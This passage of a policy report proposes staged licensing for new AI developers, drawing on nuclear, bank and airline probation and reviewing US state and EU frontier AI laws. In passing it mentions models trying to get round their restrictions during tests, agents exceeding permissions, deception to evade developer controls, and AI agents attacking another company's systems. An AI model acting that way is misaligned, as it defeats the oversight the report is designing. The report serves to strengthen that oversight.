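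These hold points mainly concern the design and analysis of equipment important to safety, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory hold points for new reactor facilities*. The regulator would also need to reassess a first-time builder's organisation, as ONR planned to do before the first nuclear concrete was poured at Hinkley Point C.

A hold point can also be set at a numerical limit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, when OPG refurbished one of Darlington's older reactors, it needed consent to exceed 1 per cent of full power, and could then go no higher than 35 per cent while it did further tests. The regulator could compare the reactor's behaviour at each level with the engineers' predictions before allowing more power.

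In November 2026, OPG announced that the new reactor would miss its October 2030 start date and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget. OPG blamed the supplier's unfinished engineering for a reactor that nobody had built before, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). It did not blame the hold points, which had allowed construction to start while engineers completed the detailed design and so could not protect OPG from the cost of late drawings. Because the reactor has no fuel yet, nobody can say whether the hold points have made it safer to operate.

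### Why some restrictions work better than others

The table compares the schemes by their terms and by what happens to a firm that does not meet them.

| Scheme | Limit | Duration | Test for release | If the firm falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trucking probation | None on size | 18 months | Safety audit and no outstanding order | It can lose its registration, but may return under another name |
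| British mobilisation | £50,000 of deposits | 12 months | Finished systems, staffing and capital | It may lose its authorisation |
| Australian restricted licence | Limited range of business | Two years | Small launch of a deposit and an income-earning product | It leaves the industry |
| Supervision of new US banks | More examinations and stricter capital rules | Three years, or seven from 2009 until the FDIC reversed the change | Reaching the end of the period | It fails at whatever size it has reached |
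| Shuttle America's fleet cap | Nine aircraft | Until the next review | New finding of fitness | It stays at nine aircraft |
| Darlington's hold points | Next stage of construction | Until OPG meets the commitments | Staff accept the evidence | Work waits |

A limit works best if it caps the possible harm and the regulator can measure it without relying on the firm. Limits on deposits, aircraft and reactor power all cap the possible harm. But a firm can misreport even a simple number. One trucking firm in the FreightWaves investigation had declared a single truck, but inspectors stopped its vehicles 801 times in 46 states. The declared number was useful only because somebody could compare it with independent records.

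The regulator also needs enough inspectors. Canadian staff could check every document for one reactor, and British supervisors can read each new bank's board papers, but FMCSA has to monitor a huge number of new firms. If a regulator can't inspect every firm on probation, it could admit fewer at a time or restrict more tightly what each may do before its audit.

An expiry date gives a firm a reason to improve only if the firm loses something when the date passes. A British bank that does nothing can lose its authorisation, but closer supervision of a new American bank ends once the bank is old enough, even if it has done nothing. Shuttle America's cap gave the airline a similar reason to improve, because it could not grow until it had proved itself again.

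Regulators find it easier to refuse a firm if stopping it does little damage. Ontario Power Generation had to provide a C$167 million financial guarantee to cover the cost of clearing the Darlington site if the project ended before fuelling. A British bank in mobilisation can repay depositors £50,000 and close. An AI developer that lost its licence would still have its trained models, so the licence would need to specify who must secure or delete them.

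## How do present AI rules and proposals treat new developers?

A new AI developer can begin its first large training run without satisfying a regulator, whereas a new British bank must satisfy its regulators before it may take more than £50,000 of deposits. The AI laws now in force or about to apply require documents and reports, and most of the American duties fall on companies that already have large revenues.

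### The laws and their thresholds

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers under nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A start-up controlled by a big company is therefore large from its first day, but one that has raised several billion dollars from minority investors is not.

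California's act, SB 53, came first (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, as amended) in March 2026 to match California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three acts together set a de facto national standard because frontier developers will operate in those states anyway.

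The European Union's AI Act has lower computing thresholds and applies regardless of revenue. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". *EU Issues First-Ever AI Safety Guidelines for High-Risk Models* (Monroe, 2026) gives the threshold for these models as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

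| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Short report at release, incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Similar; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Similar; large developers also have a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
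| California SB 813 | None | None for developers; the state will approve organisations that assess AI | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ operations, or 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Documentation; for systemic risk, also notification, assessment and mitigation | 2 August 2025 |

The EU can enforce its rules against new models from August 2026 and against older ones from August 2027, according to LexBlog. Developers of these models may also sign a voluntary EU code of practice. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the rules, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty.

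### One laboratory under all five laws

Suppose the well-funded laboratory from the first section has no revenue when it begins a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in March 2027. It releases the model in September and earns $200 million that year and $2 billion in 2028.

On the day training begins, the laboratory becomes a frontier developer in all three states. From then on, it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to life. California and Illinois also forbid it to punish employees for reporting a serious danger, but these rules protect only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. At a small laboratory that may be very few people, although general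 whistleblower law still applies.

When it releases the model in September, the laboratory must publish a transparency report. A company without large revenues must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but it does not have to include any test results. A large developer would also have to summarize its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

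If the laboratory also offers the model in Europe, it has to do much more. It must assess and reduce systemic risks and, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, notify the EU's AI Office. Providers are also expected to work informally with the office's technical staff. This could show the office early on how the company operates, but it is not a test the company has to pass.

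In January 2029 the laboratory starts to count as large under the three American states' laws, because its 2028 revenue was above $500 million. It must then publish a safety framework and send each state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Its first Illinois audit is due to begin 90 days later, on 1 April 2029, just over two years after training started. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough power. An inspector would want to know this before a dangerous training run, but by the time of the audit the laboratory has trained and sold its first model and probably trained several more.

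None of these jurisdictions requires anyone to examine a developer before it trains a model, even if the developer is large. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but that statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Each state publishes a list of the developers that have filed and can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing. Neither act includes a test of competence, so both requirements are registration in the terms used at the start.

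A developer that keeps its model in-house has even fewer duties. The American transparency report is due only when outsiders get access, and the EU rules apply to models placed on the market. Yet the July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The duties that apply to developers below the revenue threshold are also hard to enforce. All three acts reserve their civil penalties for large developers, so if the laboratory concealed an incident in 2027, it would face no fine under them. In California, however, an employee who suffered retaliation could sue. If the employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

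An authority will also learn little from the incident reports about whether a young company is careful. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A laboratory could therefore have dozens of precursors to such incidents in two years, report none of them, and still comply fully. If it later applied for a licence, the states would have no record of these minor events to judge it by.

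### What the federal government has added

No federal law fills these gaps. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and a new laboratory that has not signed it has made no commitments under it. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

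The proposed FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original text might have prevented a state from auditing start-ups before their first big training run, while the new version would probably allow it.

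Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

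### Would licensing protect established companies?

Some critics think that going further and requiring a licence would do more harm than good. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of radio frequencies, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argues that a licence first of all excludes those who don't have one. Broadcasters received their licences in return for duties to the public, such as fairness and diversity of voices. They then persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those duties, but kept their protection from competitors.

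Wheeler was responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president made a similar proposal soon afterwards. Both had a commercial interest, because their companies could easily afford to apply for a licence, while a new rival might not be able to. That interest is a reason to examine the details of their proposals closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. Altman's licence would also have covered OpenAI's own models.

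The comparison with radio is also imperfect, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody. An AI authority could license every laboratory that met its standard, though in practice it might still exclude newcomers, depending on how much it cost to qualify and how long the decision took. Hardly any American banks opened under the FDIC's seven-year rule, though the weak economy was partly to blame.

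In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, thousands of applications will depend on the same model and share its security flaws. They also argue that licensed companies would gain influence over policy and could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. They would prefer a varied group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations to develop and evaluate advanced models.

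There is little evidence of what compliance costs a young developer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but this does not measure what any company spends on lawyers, tests or reports. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. California's act has been in force for eleven months, so a survey of the companies it covers could start to provide real figures.

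Matt Schruers, who leads the association, also argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His example was online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the data they may keep. The argument is weaker for frontier developers, because the three states use nearly the same definitions and ask for most of the same documents. The remaining differences, such as the deadline for incident reports, are modest.

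A fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small firm, though. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of a $1 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $20 million one. The burden depends on the firm's budget, so a laboratory with no revenue but several billion dollars in the bank could pay easily.

### Ways to reduce the cost of entry

High thresholds are the simplest protection for small companies, and the states already use them. The states could also scale fees to a developer's size. New York and Illinois will divide the cost of running their schemes "pro rata" among large developers, but neither act explains how to calculate the shares. Suppose a scheme costs $6 million a year and covers six developers with combined revenues of $200 billion. If the shares were equal, each developer would pay $1 million. If they were based on revenue, a newcomer among the six with revenue of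 $600 million would pay $18,000.

Another way is to let a company reuse its compliance work. Illinois plans to designate federal rules it considers equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows them will also satisfy the state. Under California's SB 813, officials must accept existing audits where practicable. The EU lets small firms meet certain duties more easily, such as by using simplified technical documentation, according to the European Commission.

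Shared services could help too. If the state funds the work, SB 53 provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster with expert staff. If those experts also ran safety tests, a laboratory with 30 employees would not have to build its own testing team, but it would still have to understand the results well enough to judge and use them.

### Certification by choice

A government can also leave certification voluntary and reward companies that obtain it. In 2025 Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating firms, proposed that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certificate could partly substitute for the safety record that a new developer lacks.

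California has adopted part of this idea in a law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. Auditors can then apply for this status, and developers can choose to hire them. The law expressly does not require an audit to develop or release a model. On the same day, the governor also signed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

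The final law rewards developers much less than Ball proposed. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version might have protected developers of certified models from liability. Under the version that passed, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 315, the act that Illinois passed, contains no such shield.

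A smaller reward will attract fewer companies. But publishing a protocol is easy, and a large reward that protects a developer from lawsuits gives it less reason to follow the protocol carefully. Start-ups may also respond less to the offer than big companies do, because investors in a failing start-up can lose only what they put in, whether or not victims sue.

The least careful laboratories are the least likely to apply for voluntary certification, so an authority would mostly learn about firms that worried it less. Developers also choose and pay their assessors, as nuclear companies do with outside reviewers. SB 813 only partly addresses this, by banning payment that depends on the result and requiring procedures for suspending assessors for poor work. The criteria concern AI systems "in operation", so it is unclear whether an assessor would look at a laboratory that had not yet trained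 its first large model.

### Can anyone enforce the rules on small teams?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce a licence, because malicious developers would ignore it and finding them would require ever closer monitoring of data centres as training became cheaper. They point out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. If language models followed the same path, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million a little over four years later, so a licence would help for a few years at most.

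Falcon, Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a cheap model, does not show that a small team could already train a frontier model. Training it took 384 Nvidia A100 chips 60 days, which they estimate cost less than $1 million, though it would have cost $2.3 million at the highest hourly price they quote. Even with each chip running at its full rated speed of about 312 trillion operations a second, the run could have used no more than about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. A company that crosses that threshold today needs many chips, a data centre and usually investors, all of which are hard to hide.

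Adapting an existing model is far easier than training a new one. Wheeler compares the people who might do it to pirate radio operators, one of whom his agency found using a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He also quotes a leaked Google memo's claim that experimenting with models now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". A licence for big laboratories would not stop such people. But regulators enforce the rules on licensed broadcasters despite pirate stations, and an authority that could supervise only the visible companies would still cover those training the most powerful new models.

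The same facts also support the opposite objection, that exempting small firms ignores how dangerous their models may be. An adapter that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards could create a serious hazard on a tiny budget. It would probably fall outside the California and New York acts. Both count the computing power used in the original training toward the threshold for a frontier model, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the adapter has used only a little. The Illinois wording is less clear, and no court appears to have settled the question.

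Lowering the threshold to cover everyone who adapts a model would also bring in thousands of harmless projects, with the drawbacks that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. It would make more sense to put duties on whoever publishes the weights of a highly capable model, because publication is the last point at which a few identifiable companies control the model.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the act's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this.

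The department must also consider whether "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" companies. Revenue is a poor measure of resources for a laboratory funded mainly by investors. If California and Illinois also counted the capital a company had raised, the laboratory in the example would be a large developer when it began training in 2027, and its first audit would be due in 2028.

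## How could a staged licence for a new AI developer work?

Under a staged licence, a developer would qualify for each stage with evidence from the one before. A new laboratory could start without a full safety record, and the authority could still examine it before its first large training run. Several published proposals contain parts of this idea, but none appears to offer a new developer a provisional licence that expires unless the developer passes a review.

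### Published designs

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence. Firms that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically if their product added no significant capability. An applicant for a training licence would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut the system down. If a developer broke certain prohibitions, such as the one on letting a model escape its designated environment, the regulator could take away its licences and delete its systems.

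The compute licence would cover quite small computing clusters. About 320 chips of the type that trained Falcon can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second at their rated speed, but they would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ in total. The authority would therefore know a new laboratory's suppliers long before the laboratory itself needed a licence. ControlAI does not propose different terms for a developer without a record, and its licences have no trial period.

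An older British idea is closer to a trial. GovAI (2023), a research organisation, recommended that the government explore tiered access to a planned public computing resource. Researchers who wanted larger amounts of computing power would have to show that they had used it responsibly, or let outsiders review their systems.

*Model Legislation* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, would base permits on independent private audits. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an earlier bill from the same group, which sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers would have had to check medium-concern systems for capability gains every month and get permits for high-concern ones. Officials would have used rubrics to judge each application as a whole. Judging applications this way gives a new firm with unusual strengths a fair chance, but makes the result hard to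 predict.

A ballot initiative proposed in California came closest to regulating growth. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) explains that a new commission would have issued yearly certificates to frontier companies and could have revoked them. Companies would have had to give notice of "capability expansions", which the commission could have delayed in limited circumstances. The initiative based its size thresholds on factors such as valuation, capital raised or spending, so it could have covered a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

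Some bills in Congress would require permission or testing. S. 2938 would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The threshold for an advanced system is 10²⁶ operations (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further and proposes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Laboratories would then need a permit to work on "advanced" AI, which the regulator could redefine as the technology changed (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

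Other proposals concentrate on the largest companies. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the pseudonymous newsletter amuse on X, reports that the FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The framework behind Anthropic's own draft bill covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its spending on AI research is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These designs add scrutiny as a company gets bigger, whereas probation is strictest when the authority knows least about the firm.

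In November 2026 California's government recommended independent testing through training, development and deployment, with power to order an emergency shutdown. The press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", but a summary of the same report, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, mentions only major developers of advanced models. Whether the standards would cover a new laboratory depends on which wording the legislature adopts. The recommendations are not law, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

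### One laboratory in six stages

Suppose a new laboratory with 60 employees wants to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The scheme below is an illustration with invented limits and deadlines. It uses ControlAI's threshold, so a laboratory whose training runs never exceed 10²⁵ operations would not have to apply for a licence.

| Stage | Permitted activity | Hold point | Authority's deadline | If the laboratory fails |
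|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-application advice | Training up to 10²⁵ operations, as for any firm | Acceptance of a complete application | 30 days | It may correct the application and try again |
| Small-scale training | The same scale, under inspection, for at least three months | Start of the large run | 45 days | It stays at this scale; the provisional licence expires after 12 months |
| Large training run | One run of up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations | At 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and before anyone uses the finished model | 3 days at each of the first two; 14 at the end | The run stops, and it must secure or delete the saved copies |
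| Internal use | Up to 200 agents at once on an isolated network, for at least a month | First outside customer | 21 days | It switches the agents off and goes back to testing |
| Limited release | Up to 5,000 identified customers, for at least two months | General release | 30 days | Customers lose access, and the model returns to internal use |
| General release | Sale to anyone through servers the laboratory controls | Any growth trigger | 30 days for each review | The authority restores an earlier limit |

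Before applying for a licence, the laboratory shows the authority who would run safety, which decisions investors can overrule, which services it buys from other companies, and how it would contain a misbehaving model. The authority, not the laboratory, chooses the topics, and it states in writing that its advice does not count as approval.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that, before development begins, developers should have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. A new developer can't do this fully because nobody yet knows what its model will be able to do. In this illustration, the developer makes a case only for the next stage and updates that case with each stage's results.

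The provisional licence for small-scale training requires the laboratory to work as if the full licence were in force, much as Sizewell C did before it was licensed, but gives it no new rights. Inspectors compare its incident register with its computer logs, stage an unannounced emergency, and interview all 60 employees. If the laboratory fails, it can carry on with the same small models, so refusing it the full licence disrupts little apart from its plans.

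The large run needs hold points because some hazards appear during training. The laboratory can send the authority a saved copy 10²⁵ operations before a hold point, which is about six days if the run takes four months. If the tests go well, the laboratory will have an answer before the computers would have to stop. The authority compares the results with those from earlier copies. Suppose the model tries to get round its restrictions in four of every 1,000 test tasks at the first hold point and 19 at the second. The authority then refuses consent until the laboratory has strengthened the model's isolation and shown that it can detect the attempts.

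Someone also has to stop the laboratory from training past the limit, and the cloud company that rents out the chips could do this. GovAI's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* points out that regulators could control how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a chip for a set number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new key.

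Internal use is a separate stage before release because a model can do damage even without customers. To leave this stage, the laboratory must hand over a month of complete agent logs, explain every time an agent exceeded its permissions, and switch off all 200 agents on demand. During this stage, it may not use the model to develop a successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally sceptical of new AI rules but thinks that evaluating internal models before they work on their successors seems practical, at least in principle. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them. In this scheme the authority does both, using outside testers it chooses.

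*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that capability thresholds guide what developers do but barely address which customers may obtain a capability. During limited release, the developer checks each customer's identity and purpose and gives dangerous functions only to those who need them. It must then show how quickly it noticed misuse and cut off the people responsible. Before general release, inspectors also simulate a week in which reports of misuse arrive at ten times the usual rate.

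Even with permission for general release, the laboratory would need separate consent to publish the model's weights, because neither it nor the authority could recall copies afterwards.

The authority could take up to 146 days over these decisions. The laboratory needs about ten months for its own work, including the four-month run, so it would reach general release about 15 months after applying. That is a serious delay in a fast-moving field. The delay would be shorter for a second model of similar size, which could start at the third stage.

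### What should reopen a review

The authority's judgement applies to the organisation it examined, so it should look again when the organisation has changed substantially. New and established firms could have the same growth triggers, all measured from the last review:

- The firm has doubled its staff.
- It has tripled the computing power it can use.
- It has tripled the number of autonomous agents it runs at once, and now runs more than 100.
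- It plans a new kind of deployment, such as publishing weights, giving the model access to payment systems, or using it to develop a successor.
- The person with the power to halt a run has left without an approved deputy, or a quarter of the safety staff have left within six months.

A firm that reaches a trigger may keep operating at its current size but may not grow further until the authority has reviewed the changes. It can ask for the review early, for example when it signs a contract for more chips, so it may not have to stop growing. Growth is measured from the last review, so a firm that expands in many small steps also reaches a trigger.

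Different firms will reach different triggers first. The 60-person laboratory might double its staff in six months. A developer with 5,000 employees might take years to do so, but it could triple its agents in a week by changing a setting.

Reviews held only on fixed dates would miss rapid growth between them. Suppose the laboratory has 60 staff and 100 agents at one annual review, and doubles its staff every six months and its agents every two. By the next annual review it has 240 staff, at least three quarters of whom are new, and 6,400 agents. The agent trigger would first apply after a little more than three months, at 300 agents, and twice more that year. A yearly review would also have been too slow for ValuJet. The authority should still keep a yearly review, since a firm can become careless without growing, and outsiders may find new ways to misuse a model that has not changed.

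The triggers are based on counts because firms and regulators can disagree about vaguer terms. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest models must report "serious incidents". OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests this may be partly because the legal definition is uncertain. California's proposed term "capability expansions" could have caused similar disagreements.

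Counting agents can mislead, because a firm can replace ten agents with one that works ten times as long. The authority should therefore also ask how much computing power the agents use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's panel has recommended a related requirement, that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

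### Comparing refusal, full admission and a stage

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the laboratory is safe. Full admission brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 50 if it is not. The expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the expected harm is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the authority should refuse if its only choices are full admission and refusal. A stage that keeps 40 per cent of the benefit and lets through 10 per cent of the harm has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and an expected harm of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so the authority should admit the laboratory to that stage rather than refuse it.

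| Decision | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit fully | 7 | 15 | −8 |
| Admit to a stage whose limit works | 2.8 | 1.5 | +1.3 |
| Admit to a stage whose limit does not reduce harm | 2.8 | 15 | −12.2 |

The stage also produces evidence about whether a laboratory is safe. Suppose 90 per cent of safe laboratories and 30 per cent of unsafe ones pass the review at the end of the stage. A laboratory that passes then has an 87.5 per cent chance of being safe. Admitting it fully would bring an expected benefit of 8.75 and an expected harm of 6.25, so the authority can now accept an applicant it should have refused at the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on regulating firms argues that reducing uncertainty about frontier risks may be the chief task of regulation for now, and a stage with a good review would help with that.

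In the last row of the table, staging is worse than full admission because the public loses most of the benefit and still faces all the harm. This can happen with AI if someone steals the weights during a limited release or the developer publishes them, because the limit of 5,000 customers does not restrict anyone who has a copy. The limit also does not help if the model attacks another company's computers during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

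The result can reverse even if the limit partly works. With these figures, a stage is better than refusal only if it lets through less than 19 per cent of the harm. Suppose a tenth of the harm would come from theft or the training run itself, which the limit does not affect, and the limit prevents 90 per cent of the rest. The stage then lets through 19 per cent of the harm and roughly breaks even. If half the harm would come from theft or training, the expected harm is 8.25 against a benefit of 2.8. The authority should therefore examine security and containment before the large training run, when it can still prevent these harms.

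A limit on customers may also reduce harm less than it seems, because a single customer could cause a disaster. If one customer in a million would try to cause one, a release to 5,000 people has a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a person. If one in 10,000 would, the chance is 39 per cent. How much the limit helps depends on how well the laboratory checks its customers.

### Provisional permission can become permanent

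Once a developer has spent money relying on a provisional licence, officials hesitate to end it, as with a nuclear site licence. Long contracts for computing power make this worse. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, and argues that this creates a strong incentive against any pause.

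The best protection is to make each stage of the licence expire automatically. A laboratory that has not passed by the end of a stage would return to the previous one, without anybody having to decide to punish it. The law could allow one extension, with published reasons, though the experience of Australia's banking regulator shows that good reasons for an extension are easy to find. The authority could also require the laboratory's chip contracts to include a right to cancel or resell if the authority refuses consent, and require the laboratory to keep money in reserve to secure its model weights if it closes.

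These measures are enough only while the laboratory is small. Once hospitals or government departments depend on its model, restoring an earlier limit would harm people who had done nothing wrong. The authority will then probably require the laboratory to fix its problems while it keeps operating, as regulators do with large banks.

### Firms can perform for the review

A laboratory that knows what inspectors like to see can behave well until it has its licence. In the calculation above, passing the review justifies full admission only if fewer than 42 per cent of unsafe laboratories pass. If coaching raises that share to 60 per cent, a laboratory that passes has only a 78 per cent chance of being safe, and the authority should keep it restricted.

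Surprise visits, internal records and interviews with former staff make it harder for a laboratory to fake good conduct. Extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, as California's panel recommended, would also help. The laboratory would have to keep up the pretence for more than a year, through several reviews and while hiring new staff who might not know about it.

The hardest test for managers, and the one the authority most wants to see, is whether they would delay a launch when a rival has just released a better model. No review can guarantee that this situation will arise before general release. If it doesn't, inspectors will have only rehearsals as evidence of what managers would do.

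### The authority may not have enough people

ONR used the equivalent of eight or nine full-time staff to assess one new nuclear company. Suppose an AI authority needed ten for each developer. The Carnegie Endowment paper counts five to ten American firms at the frontier, so if ten newcomers also applied, the authority would need up to 200 people. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost up to $60 million a year. California's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission in the ballot initiative would cost tens of millions a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on companies. ControlAI also suggests fees in the American version of its proposal. The growth triggers would show the authority when a firm needed more inspectors, which the FAA's staffing model failed to do for ValuJet.

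Funding will not immediately produce qualified assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors among the things that do not yet exist and will take several years to build. The newsletter amuse on X objects that a shortage of assessors can act as a ban. A new laboratory could run out of money while waiting to be assessed, even if the rules are reasonable.

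Assessors can also come to depend on the companies they assess. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. CalMatters quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories. The panel suggested that state officials could assign the auditors. A licence could also require developers to supply the necessary computing power on fixed terms, so that auditors would not depend on a developer's goodwill to get it.

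Proposals differ on whether existing government testers should do this work. The British version of ControlAI's proposal would turn the UK's AI Security Institute into the regulator, while the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it should remain a technical body without regulatory powers. As a compromise, the AI Security Institute could run the tests and a separate authority could decide on licences, though both would hire from the same small group of experts. None of these arrangements fully solves the shortage of experts in the first few years, so the authority will have to either admit few applicants at a time, which protects established companies, or examine applicants less thoroughly.

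### Deadlines can force weak approvals

A deadline protects an applicant from indefinite delay, but it can push an official to approve something she does not understand. American officials faced this pressure when they had to get three test reactors started by July 2026.

The law can reduce the pressure by not treating a missed deadline as approval. If the authority misses a deadline, the laboratory stays in its current stage, a named senior official must explain the delay within a week, and the laboratory can ask a court to order a decision. The court should not be able to order an approval just because the authority was late. The authority may pause the deadline once, for missing information, and must then list everything it needs.

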